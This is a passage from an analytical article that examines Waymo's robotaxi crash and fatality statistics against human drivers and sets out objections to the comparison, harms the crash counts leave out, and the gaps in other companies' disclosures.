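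In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, that rate would give about six. Waymo had two, since the Dallas crash came after June and in a city outside the mileage count. If Waymo's cars were exactly as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, the chance of two or fewer would be

$$e^{-6}\left(1+6+\frac{6^2}{2}\right)\approx6\%$$

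This is encouraging but not conclusive, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Its mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths.

It may soon be clearer whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. If fatal crashes continued at the same rate, Waymo would have three after about 400 million miles, compared with nine for human drivers. That would be just enough for a 95% interval to exclude the human rate. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March. At roughly 50 million more a quarter, it could reach 400 million in early 2027. Fatal crashes in a single month could still change the result. On 16 November 2026, a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries, according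 to Wong (2026), *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose its own benchmark, and the choice makes a big difference. The table shows injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco.

| Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2022 to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, since Waymo uses only the city and gives extra weight to its busier parts. That is a sensible way to match the conditions its cars drive in, but it makes the result depend on a model. Waymo's 0.67 is still 47% lower than the IIHS figure of 1.27, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes and includes quieter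 areas, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of the advantage much more than whether there is one.

Neither comparison includes freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to report a separate result, so the 82% figure is not evidence about safety on freeways, from which California barred its cars in November. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do, that could explain part of the reduction in injuries.

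Both comparisons also pool many software versions. Waymo replies, correctly, that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. The average has at least been stable: in March, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 271 million, so the most recent 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones. But a fault in a single release may not show up in an average. The release that made cars drive past loading school buses caused no known collisions, so it does not show up in these figures.

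A more basic objection is that human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Impaired and inattentive drivers would have to account for at least 68% of crash involvements for the remaining drivers to match Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study. That seems unlikely, since many of those involved in crashes were hit by someone else. If the share were 40%, and those drivers covered 5% of the miles, the others would have about 2.6 crashes per million miles, twice Waymo's rate.

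Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and note that a lower crash rate than average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". An average crash rate also can't show what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a careful driver would have avoided hitting the girl in Santa Monica.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Only 6 of those 31 crashes caused known or possible injuries, compared with 15 of 33 when the car was occupied. Waymo had 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers when crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both groups. If its empty cars had had injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 66%. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether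 or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

Empty trips also add traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If a robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile but drives two miles for each mile a passenger travels, it would still have 64% fewer injury crashes per passenger mile than someone driving themselves. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by over 80% before crashes increased. That figure is too low if robotaxis replace car trips, because they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before injury crashes increased. The calculation doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise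 have walked or taken a bus, since their robotaxi trips add risk without removing a human driver.

### Harms that crash counts leave out

On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion destroyed an apartment building in Dallas and killed three people. As fire engines approached, an empty Waymo stood sideways across the road. According to a press release on Business Wire, a deputy constable reached in and took hold of the steering wheel, and a remote agent then asked for his name, badge number and agency before helping. Hoodline (2026) reports that firefighters were already at the scene when the building exploded, and neither account says that the blocked road made the outcome worse. But none of the tables above would include a death caused by a delay like this, or the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

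Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. If a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the comparison would leave out the crash. The rule is reasonable because police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But it would favor a fleet that stops in traffic more often than people do.

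Cities could similarly measure these harms as blocked emergency vehicles per million miles. To tell whether robotaxis are worse than human drivers, cities would also have to record how often human drivers get in the way.

### What other companies disclose

The federal file contains 1,434 crashes of automated vehicles from June 2025 to July 2026, and Waymo cars were involved in 1,200 of them, by Reyes's count. These counts can't be used to compare how dangerous the companies' cars are, because companies must report crashes but not how far they drive. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

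The IIHS researchers found ten Zoox crashes serious enough to report, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the cars' mileage. If Zoox's cars had driven 2.5 million miles, their crash rate would match that of human drivers, and if they had driven 7.8 million, it would match Waymo's lower rate. The records list none of the ten crashes as driverless, so even with the mileage, the rate would mainly measure how the cars performed with a person on board.

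Crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving don't show how safe the company's driverless cars are, because a human is supposed to prevent the system's mistakes. The crash rate could reflect how alert drivers were, or whether they trusted the software too much, as well as how good the software was. Calculating a rate for Tesla's driverless cars would require counting their mileage and crashes separately from those of cars with a supervisor on board.

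US reports don't cover robotaxis on Chinese roads. Even a very large mileage wouldn't show that an operator's cars there are safe, because readers would also need a complete list of crashes, the threshold for including them and a human crash rate for the same streets. Waymo's results can't replace this data, because other companies use different software, sensors and rules for when to stop.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want one up-to-date record per crash, since reading hundreds of descriptions by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. NHTSA could then calculate a rate for every company operating in the United States within weeks, whereas the IIHS study appeared 19 months after the last crash it covered.
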